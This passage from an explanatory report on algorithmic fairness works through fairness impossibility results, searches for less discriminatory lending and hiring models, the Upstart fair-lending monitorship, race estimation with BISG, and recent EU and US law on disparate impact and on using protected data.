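The original theorems establish that something has to give, without specifying how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply an amount. Their result covers scores that are accurate on average for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. It adds up two kinds of unfairness. Miscalibration is the difference in repayment between people in different groups with the same score, and imbalance is the difference in average score between people in different groups with the same outcome. Each difference counts for more where both groups are well represented. For a yes-or-no outcome, the weighted total always equals

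mean squared error × (group A's share of repayers − group A's share of defaulters)

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, so it falls as predictions improve. In the lender example, each approved applicant gets a score of 0.90 and each refused applicant gets 0.23, because those are the shares who would repay. The mean squared error is then 0.117. Group A makes up 57% of the repayers and 33% of the defaulters, a difference of 0.238. Multiplying the error by this difference gives a total of 0.028 for miscalibration and imbalance combined. About 60% of that is miscalibration among the refused applicants, and the rest is imbalance, because group A's defaulters have higher scores on average than group B's.

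When the lender approves only 30 of group A's defaulters, total unfairness falls by 17%, to 0.023, because the lender's predictions have become more accurate. The imbalance disappears, leaving only miscalibration. A change that left accuracy the same could only have moved unfairness from one kind to the other. In tests on standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness techniques largely moved unfairness in this way, and that techniques which reduced accuracy tended to increase the total.

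The total can understate harm because differences in opposite directions cancel out. A system could overrate group A's defaulters and underrate its repayers, and the sum would look small. The identity takes this simple form only for yes-or-no outcomes. For a numerical outcome, such as the share of a loan repaid, Elzayn and Goldin construct a case in which an imperfect model is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups' averages differ.

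Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, calculate how much unfairness a useful decision requires. They measure usefulness as the share of repayers approved minus the share of defaulters approved, and prove that in each group

usefulness ≤ (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) ÷ gap in base rates

The version of the lender with equal error rates is exactly at this limit. It approves 90% of repayers and 15% of defaulters, so its usefulness is 0.75. Its selection rates differ by 0.15 and its error rates do not differ, so the limit is 0.15 divided by the 0.20 gap in repayment rates, which is also 0.75. To halve the gap in selection rates while keeping the error rates equal, the lender would have to halve its usefulness, for example by approving a random half of applicants automatically and assessing the rest as before. The original lender was well inside the limit, so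 it was more unfair than its usefulness required.

The same paper proves that no finite list of tests can certify that a model is fair. As long as the data for the two groups differ in some way, a model can pass every test on the list and still fail another one. This is a useful warning for an organisation that buys a system because it "passed all fairness tests". But the proof uses a very strict standard that counts any statistical difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness. Many such differences, for instance in applicants' hobbies, would not matter to a lending decision. Smola and Smola recommend choosing criteria to suit the people a decision affects.

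*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) shows that a lender may be unable to satisfy even one fairness criterion without losing accuracy. Suppose the best possible model wrongly predicts repayment for 10% of group B. If the lender insists on equal overall accuracy, it must also get at least 10% of group A wrong, even if it could do much better. This can happen when many members of group B have little credit history.

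Than also considers a case in which a perfect model exists and the data contain no errors. Gaps can still appear because a small group supplies few examples to learn from. The proof concerns the worst data a learning method might face, so it does not estimate the gap at a typical lender, but it does show that clean data does not guarantee a fair model. The type of model can also matter, since a simple formula may be unable to represent a pattern found in only one group.

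### Whether the base rates are right

All these calculations use recorded outcomes, which may be wrong, as when managers underrate one group, or may be accurate but reflect an earlier injustice. Suppose 200 of group B's 400 defaulters would have repaid if lenders had offered them the same interest rate as group A. Both groups would then have had a base rate of 80%, and the exception for equal base rates would have applied, so the conflict between the criteria would be a result of past pricing.

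Demographic parity is the only one of the four criteria that does not use recorded outcomes, so people who distrust the records have a reason to prefer it. Bargh and colleagues note that it is widely used in law and practice, partly because reliable outcome data are often unavailable. They also recommend comparing the groups' base rates before relying on it. If the base rates really differ, equal selection rates mean different chances for people who would behave in the same way.

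Lenders also don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so they can calculate their selection rates and, eventually, their precision, but neither of their error rates. A claim that a credit or hiring system has equal error rates therefore usually depends on an estimate.

### Which criteria matter, and to whom

One response to the theorems is that some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. Hedden defends this position with an imaginary case about coins. In a simplified version, everyone in room A has a coin with a 50% chance of heads. In room B, half the people have coins with a 90% chance of heads and the other half have coins with a 10% chance. Each person's score is their coin's true chance of heads. No better prediction is possible, and it is hard to see how these scores could be unfair to anyone.

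The base rate is 50% in both rooms, but the average score of people who toss heads is 0.50 in room A and 0.82 in room B. A prediction can therefore violate balance without being unfair. Hedden concludes that only calibration might be necessary for fairness, although violations of the other criteria can still be evidence that something is wrong.

Critics object that people in rooms are a poor substitute for social groups with a history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some philosophers argue that a model's poorer performance for a disadvantaged group is unfair when it results from past injustice, and the coin example excludes past injustice by design. Others doubt that any of these statistics captures fairness. The entry quotes Ben Green and Lily Hu, who say that treating a clash of statistics as the impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the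 map for the territory". Hedden's argument also concerns predictions and leaves open whether the decisions based on them are fair. A lender with calibrated scores must still decide where to set its cut-off and what to do about the people below it.

When a system is used to make decisions, much depends on who is harmed by each kind of error. In the lending example, 90% of the people who would repay get a loan in both groups. Among those who would default, group A is approved more often, and whether this favours group A depends on the loan. If it is a small unsecured loan, group A's defaulters have received money that similar people in group B could not get. If it is a mortgage they cannot afford, they may lose their homes, in which case the higher approval rate has harmed them.

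In hiring, false negatives harm applicants and false positives mainly harm the employer, so applicants have most reason to care about equal false negative rates, and the employer about precision. The same error can also do more damage to one group than another. A wrongly refused applicant with savings can wait and apply elsewhere, but one without savings may have to borrow at a much higher price. Some philosophers conclude that the cut-off should differ between groups in such cases, but using different cut-offs could amount to disparate treatment under US law.

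Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, suggests comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives, since a difference between groups may show that the organisation is more willing to risk one kind of mistake for one group. The original lender makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives in each group (80 of each in group A, 60 of each in group B). After it equalises the error rates, group A has 30 false positives and 80 false negatives, while group B's numbers are unchanged. By this measure, only the version with equal error rates would look suspect. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness, because the ratio also depends on the base rates.

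## Searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller group gap

The conflict between fairness criteria limits even a perfect model, but few employers or lenders use models close to that limit. An ordinary model makes many mistakes, and its developer may be able to distribute them differently between groups without increasing the total.

### Many models, one level of accuracy

Researchers use the term model multiplicity for a situation where several models predict an outcome about equally well but disagree about individuals. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of each would repay. The lender can choose between two models:

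| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 60 | 60 |
| Women approved | 40 | 50 |
| Repayers refused | 30 | 25 |
| Defaulters approved | 10 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Both models are 80% accurate, but only Model 2 meets the four-fifths threshold. Model 2 may still be less profitable for the lender, because it approves five more repayers and five more defaulters than Model 1, and a default usually costs more than a good loan earns. The lender could insist that any alternative approve no more defaulters than Model 1, but fewer models would then qualify. Black and colleagues accept that firms can have good reasons for such conditions, but they would make a firm justify each one, because enough conditions could rule out every model except the firm's own.

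Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, calculated when different base rates really do force a trade-off. They measure a model's utility as the share of repayers approved minus λ times the share of defaulters approved, where λ is the weight the lender gives to bad loans. If group A has the higher base rate, the highest utility possible with equal selection rates is

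1 − (gap in base rates) × min(size of A ÷ all repayers, λ × size of B ÷ all defaulters)

In the earlier lending example, 800 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B would repay. With λ set to 1, the limit is 1 − 0.2 × 1,000/1,400, or 0.86. The lender approved 90% of all repayers and 23% of all defaulters, which gives a utility of 0.67, well below the limit. It therefore could not claim that the base rates made its gap in selection rates unavoidable.

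The formula shows that a fairer set of decisions exists, but the lender may not be able to find it without knowing who will repay. Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computation. Finding a model that comes close is much easier, at least for a firm with full information about its applicants.

### The search, step by step

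The lender first divides its past records into three parts. It uses one part to train models and another to compare them, and sets the last part aside for a final test.

To find an equally accurate model with a smaller group gap, a developer can train many candidates, varying the inputs, the treatment of missing values and the technical settings. Developers already do this to find the most accurate model, so Black and colleagues consider recording the group gap a small extra step. A developer can also try a different target. In research on US tax audits, models that predicted how much money an audit would recover had a smaller disparate impact than models that predicted whether there was fraud, and the researchers needed no new data.

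Next, the lender measures each candidate on the comparison data. Suppose four of them come out as follows:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 0.72 |
| B | 83.9% | 0.81 |
| C | 83.7% | 0.78 |
| D | 81.0% | 0.90 |

After plotting accuracy against impact ratio, the lender can drop C because B is better on both measures. A, B and D remain, and each is the most accurate candidate at its level of fairness. If the lender decided beforehand that it could accept losing half a percentage point of accuracy, it picks B.

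The lender must then test B on the records it set aside, because the smallest measured gap among the candidates is often partly due to chance. If 100 models all have a true gap of ten percentage points, and each measurement has an independent random error of about two points, the smallest measured gap will be about five points, but that model's gap on new applicants will still be ten.

Laufer and colleagues ran this kind of search on two public datasets. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, sampled up to 100 at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap and checked it on fresh data. On the larger dataset, which concerns income, the gap shrank for every type of model. It fell by 4.5 percentage points for simple decision trees, with no clear change in utility. It fell by one point or less for random forests, which combine many trees, and utility rose slightly. It fell by 1.7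 points for logistic regression, a weighted formula, but utility also fell.

On the smaller dataset, which covers credit in Germany, no reduction in the gap was statistically significant on the fresh data. The original gap was tiny, which left little to reduce, and there were too few records to detect such a small change. A lender with a small portfolio could easily announce an improvement that does not hold for its next applicants.

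### Changing the data, the objective or the cut-offs

A developer can also try to reduce the gap directly. One way is to change the training data, for example by giving more weight to successful applicants from a disadvantaged group. Reweighting did little for the mortgage models that Blattner and Nelson tested, because it didn't supply the missing information. Changing the data can also make a gap look smaller than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures, but a check against audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

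Another way is to change the training objective so that it penalises a group gap as well as wrong predictions. In adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's predictions, and the training process penalises the first model whenever the second is correct. The developer can set the size of the penalty. The method requires access to the training process, which an employer that buys a finished product rarely has.

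To set different cut-offs for different groups, a deployer needs only the finished model's scores and each applicant's group. But treating an applicant's group as relevant raises the legal problem of disparate treatment.

Narla tested cut-offs of this kind on eight tasks, two of which used the same data. The adjustment narrowed the gap in selection rates in nine of the 14 cases where it was originally above 20 percentage points. Four of the five failures came from measuring tiny groups. One test set contained a single Native American defendant, whose result could swing the measured gap. With groups of fewer than 30 people left out, the adjustment narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. The last failure disappeared when Narla chose the cut-offs on data that the model had not been trained on.

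When the original gap was below five points, the adjustment widened it in three of four cases. This is limited evidence of harm, because the increases were between 0.1 and 2.2 points and all four cases came from two loan datasets in which the groups were income bands or types of business, not protected traits. It is still a good reason to measure the gap before trying to correct it.

A more serious problem appeared in the same loan data. One model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. After the adjustment the rates were almost equal, but only because the model flagged about 40% of borrowers in every group, up from less than 4% overall. The actual default rate was 20%. A lender that reported only the ratio would have claimed success while refusing far more people from every group.

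The loss of accuracy varied just as widely. On data about law graduates, three models closed nearly all of the racial gap in predicted bar exam passes. One lost one percentage point of accuracy, and the other two lost about 15. Narla's method also changed what the cut-offs were meant to optimise, so some of that loss is unrelated to fairness.

A measured loss of accuracy is also only as reliable as the records used to measure it. If managers underrate group B, a model that corrects for their bias will match the ratings less closely, so its measured accuracy will fall even though it predicts actual performance better.

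### Should firms have a duty to search?

Under the three-step test for disparate impact, the complainant usually has to find the less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues argue that the developer is better placed to find it, because it already compares models in its normal work. They also argue that a firm cannot call a model "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups. They would therefore make the search part of the firm's justification at the second step, and still let the complainant propose a better model at the third.

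To meet this duty, a firm would need procedures for obtaining or inferring demographic data, measuring disparate impact before and after launch, searching for alternatives, and deciding when to adopt one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. A larger gap would call for more effort, and the firm could not use the money already spent on a model it should not have launched as an excuse.

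The proposal has some precedent. In the early 1970s, several federal appeals courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. The 1978 Uniform Guidelines, which the EEOC is now withdrawing, expected employers validating a test to make a reasonable search for alternatives. But federal agencies have moved away from disparate-impact liability altogether since Black and colleagues wrote in 2024, so the proposal now has less chance of official support.

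Laufer and colleagues also favour searching, but they show that a court would struggle to judge the result. Someone who has seen all the data can always construct a model that looks better. For example, an absurd rule that approved only the past applicants who repaid, but every new applicant, would have perfect accuracy on the old records and no group gap on the new ones. Developers guard against this by testing on unseen data, but by the time of a trial both sides have usually seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court has to ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, and should be wary if it is much more complex than the original.

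They also warn against punishing firms for rejecting models. In their random forest searches on the income data, the chosen model had the smallest gap on fresh data less than 40% of the time, so even an honest search will usually reject a model with a smaller gap. Black and colleagues would let a court treat a rejected model as evidence that the firm knew of an alternative. That seems fair only if the model already looked better in the firm's records when it was rejected.

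### The Upstart monitorship

The fullest public account of such a search concerns Upstart, a vendor whose machine-learning model helps banks and investors approve and price personal loans. The model uses data on applicants' education, which worried two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center. In December 2020 they and Upstart appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

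The monitor found no sign that any single input was a close proxy for race. It did find an impact ratio below 0.90, its threshold for concern, for black applicants. It then searched for alternatives by removing different combinations of inputs and adjusting the training settings. In Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), the monitor singled out two of the resulting models and compared them with Upstart's own:

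| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The error score, whose formula is confidential, combines mistakes about default and about early repayment. Models 2 and 4 both raised approvals of black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group's impact ratio to at least 0.90. The monitor thought Model 2 was probably a viable alternative but found Model 4 too inaccurate to recommend. By then Upstart had replaced its original model, so the monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the monitor's method to future versions.

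Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) records that Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but not the monitor's test of whether an alternative model is accurate enough. Upstart said in its announcement that the monitor's approach would unacceptably compromise accuracy.

Suppose a lender tests its current model on five samples of borrowers and gets error scores of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. The average is 100, with an uncertainty of about seven points either way. An alternative model's error is five points higher on every sample, averaging 105. Under the monitor's method, the alternative is acceptable because 105 is within the range the lender already tolerates from its current model. Upstart's method compares the two models sample by sample, so the alternative is rejected for being worse every time.

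Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor's range also depends on how much testing the lender does. The monitor put it at ten points with five samples, but said it would be closer to five points with the 15 samples that Upstart normally uses, so a lender that tested carelessly would have to accept larger losses in accuracy. But Upstart's method can reject an alternative over a difference too small to matter. The monitor warned that lenders would rarely adopt an alternative under such a strict rule, since they have already tuned the current model to do well on the chosen score.

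Both sides needed an agreed limit on the financial loss. The estimated 3.6% fall in profit comes closest to measuring that loss, but the monitor had to assume that Upstart's existing model was correct, which tends to make any model that disagrees with it look worse. In a separate test, an alternative that was 8.9 points worse on loans from the training period was only 0.4 points worse on later ones. This suggests the loss may shrink in practice, although the monitor used a simplified model and chose the alternative partly with information from the later period.

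Black and colleagues cite the monitorship as proof that searches work. It shows that a modest search can find a model with a smaller gap in a real lending system. But Model 2 scored slightly worse than Upstart's own model, and the monitor said that some loss of accuracy was common in its experience. The case is better evidence that a search can narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy than with none. Upstart later adopted its own debiasing method and said it could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not check this.

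### When equally good models disagree about a person

Multiplicity also means that a person may be refused partly because of which model the developer happened to pick, when another model, just as accurate, would have approved her.

Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree about at most 20% of applicants, because when two yes-or-no predictions differ, one of them must be wrong. With more models, the number of people who get conflicting predictions can grow. For example, if ten models assess the same ten people and each is wrong about a different person, every model is 90% accurate and every person gets one wrong prediction. Yet nine of the ten models agree about each person, so a model picked at random would still have a 90% chance of being right about any one of them.

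*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) makes the same point with criminal justice data. The number of good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, and the models may disagree much less than worst-case calculations suggest.

An employer or lender can measure how many of its own applicants receive conflicting predictions from equally accurate models. In tests on US employment data, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small set of models was enough to estimate this number, provided that the models differed in both their training data and their settings. In one comparison, a small set came close to the result from about two million models.

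A lender could therefore train ten such models and count how many would refuse each applicant. If all ten refuse her, the lender can defend its decision as based on her application, but if five do, it has little basis for telling her that she is too great a risk. The reasons it gives her may also be weakly supported. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) describes how several explanations of the same case can seem equally plausible. One model's explanation might be her short time in a job, and another's might be her card balance.

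The lender could ask such applicants for more information or send their applications to a human reviewer. Averaging the ten models' scores would make them more stable, but applicants near the cut-off would still be near it.

The number of interviews in hiring is usually fixed, so if an employer switches to an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, some applicants gain an interview and others lose one. Those who lose out can fairly say they were no less qualified than the people who replaced them, but the people the old model rejected could have said the same.

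## Using protected data to find and correct bias

To look for a model with a smaller gap between groups, a deployer has to measure the gap, and for that it needs to know or estimate which group each person belongs to. Privacy law, especially in the EU, restricts holding that information, and discrimination law, especially in the United States, restricts acting on it. A company that keeps no such data avoids both problems but cannot find out whether its system is biased.

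### Estimating race from a name and an address

US employers commonly ask applicants to state their race and sex on a voluntary form. Lenders outside the mortgage market generally may not ask about race, so they estimate it, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people who share a surname, and adjusts them for where the applicant lives:

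P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The last term is the share of the country's people of that race who live in the applicant's area. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the lender must rescale the results to make the probabilities for all races add up to 1.

Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two races, and that half the people with an applicant's surname are black and half are white. Her area is home to one in 10,000 of the country's black adults and one in 40,000 of its white adults. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each race gives a ratio of four to one, so the method estimates an 80% chance that she is black. It assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live, which is only roughly true.

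The lender can then label each applicant with the more likely race, or count an applicant with an 80% chance of being black as 0.8 of a black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. Both approaches can distort the gap in approval rates between white and black applicants, even when the probabilities are correct. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. Half have an 80% chance of being black, so 400 of those 500 people are black and 100 are white. The other half have a 20% chance, so 100 are black and 400 are white. The table gives the gap in two cases. In the first, the lender approves 60% of black applicants and 80% of white ones in both halves. In the second, it approves 60% of everyone in the first half and 80% of everyone in the second, perhaps because its model uses the neighbourhood.

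| | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval depends on race | 20 points | 12 points | 7.2 points |
| Approval depends on neighbourhood | 12 points | 20 points | 12 points |

In the first case, the true impact ratio is 0.75, but the lender would calculate 0.84 from labels or 0.90 from fractions and conclude that it had met the four-fifths threshold. In the second, the true ratio is 0.84, but the lender would calculate 0.75 from labels. Fractions give the correct ratio only when black and white applicants with the same surname and area have the same chance of approval. A lender that knows only names and addresses cannot check this.

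A lender that also offers mortgages can test its estimates of race on its mortgage borrowers, whose race it has to record, though they may differ from its other customers. Sex is easier to estimate, from first names. Names and addresses are almost no help in estimating disability.

### The EU's exception for bias testing

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so an employer can usually compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules. The EU's Court of Justice has held that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such a trait indirectly, so an employer cannot avoid it by estimating ethnicity from surnames.

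The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, contains an exception that allows protected data to be processed to find and correct bias. It originally covered only vendors of high-risk systems, a class that includes most hiring and credit-scoring tools. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. The European Commission had proposed allowing the processing where it was "necessary", but the final law kept the stricter "strictly necessary" test.

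A company that relies on Article 4a has to meet several conditions:

- It must be unable to detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It must limit re-use of the data, protect them with measures such as pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes), and control and document who has access.
- It must not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
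- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.
- It must record why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition affects which tests a company should try first. A name-swap test on invented CVs uses nobody's real ethnicity, so a company would need to explain why such a test was not enough. It could often do so, because the test misses gaps like those that Anzenberg and colleagues found in CVs without names.

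The ban on sharing is awkward when an employer has the applicants' data and a vendor has the model. The employer can compare the scores by group itself and give the vendor only the totals, which are not personal data if the groups are large enough.

Many European employers have never recorded ethnicity, so they would have to ask people for it before they could use Article 4a, and those who answer may differ from those who refuse. Article 4a also does not allow an employer to treat an individual applicant differently because of her ethnicity. EU equality law still counts that as direct discrimination, apart from limited room for positive action.

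### From a firefighters' exam to an executive order

In the United States, the main conflict is over what an organisation may do after finding a gap. The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. White candidates passed at about twice the rate of black and Hispanic candidates. The city feared a disparate impact claim and discarded the results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well on the exams sued.

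The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the city might have been able to justify the exams as job-related. But the Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. The Court did not decide whether disparate impact liability is constitutional, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that it had only postponed that question.

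The Trump administration has taken up Scalia's argument. In April 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The order, as quoted by the Justice Department, objects that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, the EEOC then planned to close, by 30 September 2025, almost all pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases.

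### The new credit rule

The CFPB amended Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and the changes took effect on 21 July. The regulation had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test", meaning disparate impact, to apply to credit. It now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for such a test.

Under the new rule, a neutral input is still unlawful if it acts as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The lender in the earlier example of two segregated neighbourhoods would therefore break federal credit law if it used neighbourhood to keep black applicants out, but not if it used neighbourhood only because it predicted default.

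The CFPB says it is bringing the regulation into line with the statute's wording. NCLC replies that the statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, that Congress modelled it on *Griggs*, and that administrations of both parties had accepted disparate-impact liability under it for decades. The case for that liability is less clear-cut in credit than in employment, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII but never expressly into the credit statute. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so a court could reject the CFPB's new interpretation, but a borrower could not win just by citing the old one.

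Two non-profit groups and two companies sued the CFPB over the rule on 27 May 2026, in *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) identifies the companies as BLDS, which provides statistical analysis to lenders and others, and the software developer SolasAI. The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB exceeded its authority and skipped required procedures. They also challenge the appointment of the CFPB's acting director, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They asked the court to cancel the rule, but not to suspend it while the case continued.

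Mortgage applicants can also bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2015, and a federal proposal to repeal the housing regulation on such claims would not overturn that decision. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, borrowers depend more on state law. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

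### The Justice Department's argument

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the agency's approach to disparate impact in employment was unconstitutional. The Office reasoned that almost every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. If employers can be liable for that effect alone, their safest course is to monitor the racial results and change their practices until the results balance. In the Office's view, changing a neutral practice to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination against the people who lose out. The Office concluded that because the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate this way, the government may not pressure employers to do it either.

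This pressure is real. New Haven denied promotions to people who had earned them because it feared a lawsuit. However, *Ricci* already discourages that response by making it unlawful without strong evidence. The Office replies that the pressure remains even when the employer would have won the disparate impact case. It does not measure how often employers react by balancing racial numbers rather than by replacing a poor test with a better one.

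The Office reads the disparate impact section of Title VII as a way to detect hidden intent. It does not ask for the section to be struck down, but would limit claims at each of the three steps. A complainant would first need strong evidence that the particular practice caused the gap. The employer would then need only a rational business purpose, and the Office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements were job-related. The complainant's alternative would then have to work equally well at no greater cost, and if that was reasonably debatable, the employer would win. Under this standard, an employer could reject a slightly less profitable model, like the alternative that the monitor found for Upstart.

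The opinion does not address age discrimination. The Office accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, and says that disparate impact protects white people and men as much as anyone else. That could matter for the language models that favoured black or female applicants in name-swap tests.

### The replies

Critics first object on statutory grounds. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) accuses the Office of ignoring more than 50 years of settled law and what Congress intended in 1991. Two details support this criticism. The Office's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes high-school graduation, one of the two requirements the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office also relies on *Wards Cove*, a Supreme Court decision of 5 June 1989, to argue that an alternative must match the original on cost, but the 1991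 statute requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. The Office can respond that the wording it quotes comes from an earlier case, but only four justices endorsed it in that case.

The current Supreme Court might still agree with the Office. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it held that the Voting Rights Act's ban on discriminatory results applies only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office wants courts to read Title VII the same way.

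Until a court does so, employers can still be sued. Lawyers disagree about whom the opinion binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Crowell & Moring expects the EEOC to respond to disparate impact complaints by immediately issuing the letters that let workers sue for themselves. Workers would then have to pay for an investigation that the agency might once have carried out, which is a serious obstacle when the evidence is inside a vendor's model.

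States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. In *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, argue that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that disparate impact liability is constitutional. California's attorney general announced the guidance on 16 September in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026). The guidance creates no new obligations, but the attorneys general warn employers and lenders in their states not to treat the federal retreat as permission. State laws would not be entirely safe if the Supreme Court adopted the Office's constitutional argument, because equal protection binds states too.

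### Measuring a gap

Measuring a gap between groups carries the least legal risk of anything a US deployer might do with protected data. Labour economists and lawyers told Bloomberg Government that the June opinion was no reason to stop monitoring selection tools (*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*). The 14 attorneys general recommend collecting data to check whether practices are fair.

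The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the EEOC's 1978 Guidelines led employers to consider race in nearly every employment practice, because employers could not know whether a practice had an adverse impact without testing it. This is an argument against the government requiring the tests, but it does not show that an employer breaks the law by running one voluntarily.

Federal agencies are also collecting less data themselves. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end the annual reports in which large employers gave their workers' race, ethnicity and sex by job category. In NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies misused the figures to favour some groups, and that the agency can still demand data during an investigation. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, says the change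 will make discrimination harder to prove. The reports covered existing staff rather than applicants, so no one could have used them to calculate a screening tool's impact ratio. Losing the record-keeping provisions of the 1978 Guidelines matters more for those tools.

The main risk in measuring bias comes from how the employer responds to the result. If an employer finds a large gap and does nothing, a rejected applicant may use the result against it. If it changes decisions it has already made, it may repeat New Haven's mistake. Lucas told NPR that only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know workers' race and sex. Keeping the test results from the people who choose individual candidates would reduce the risk of repeating New Haven's mistake.

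### Choosing a model because of its gap

The law is least settled on whether a deployer may choose one model over another because it has a smaller gap between groups. Suppose an employer compares two equally accurate models before using either, and picks the one with an impact ratio of 0.81 over the one with 0.72. The chosen model applies the same formula to everyone and does not use race. Unlike the New Haven firefighters, nobody loses a result they had earned, because no applicant has received a score yet. The Supreme Court's remark about designing a test fairly in advance supports this choice.

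The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view of motive, saying that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Its account of *Ricci* omits the remark about test design. Lucas similarly told NPR that it is unlawful for demographic data to "motivate — in whole or in part" an employment decision. On that view, picking the model with the smaller gap could be disparate treatment of applicants who would have done better under the other.

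This position is hard to reconcile with the Office's own third step, which still makes an employer liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. To comply with that rule, an employer must be allowed to adopt such an alternative, and it would normally do so because of the smaller impact. The better reading is therefore that an employer may choose between equally effective models in advance, but employers cannot be sure that a court will agree.

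An employer can make the choice easier to defend by comparing models before launch, applying any later replacement only to future applicants, and recording reasons unrelated to race, such as dropping an input that adds no accuracy. Giving up accuracy for a smaller gap is riskier, because under the Office's test the employer had no duty to adopt the less accurate model. Using race as an input, as Li and colleagues' exploring model did, is riskier still. Training methods that use race only to adjust the model's weights fall somewhere in between, since the finished model does not need an applicant's race as an input.

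The new Regulation B poses a further problem for lenders, because its proxy clause covers inputs chosen with the intention of "advantaging" people as well as disadvantaging them. Someone could argue that a lender who adds an input to raise approvals of black applicants breaks the rule. Removing an input that harms them and predicts little seems safer, but the clause is too new for its limits to be clear.

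### Using different cut-offs for different groups

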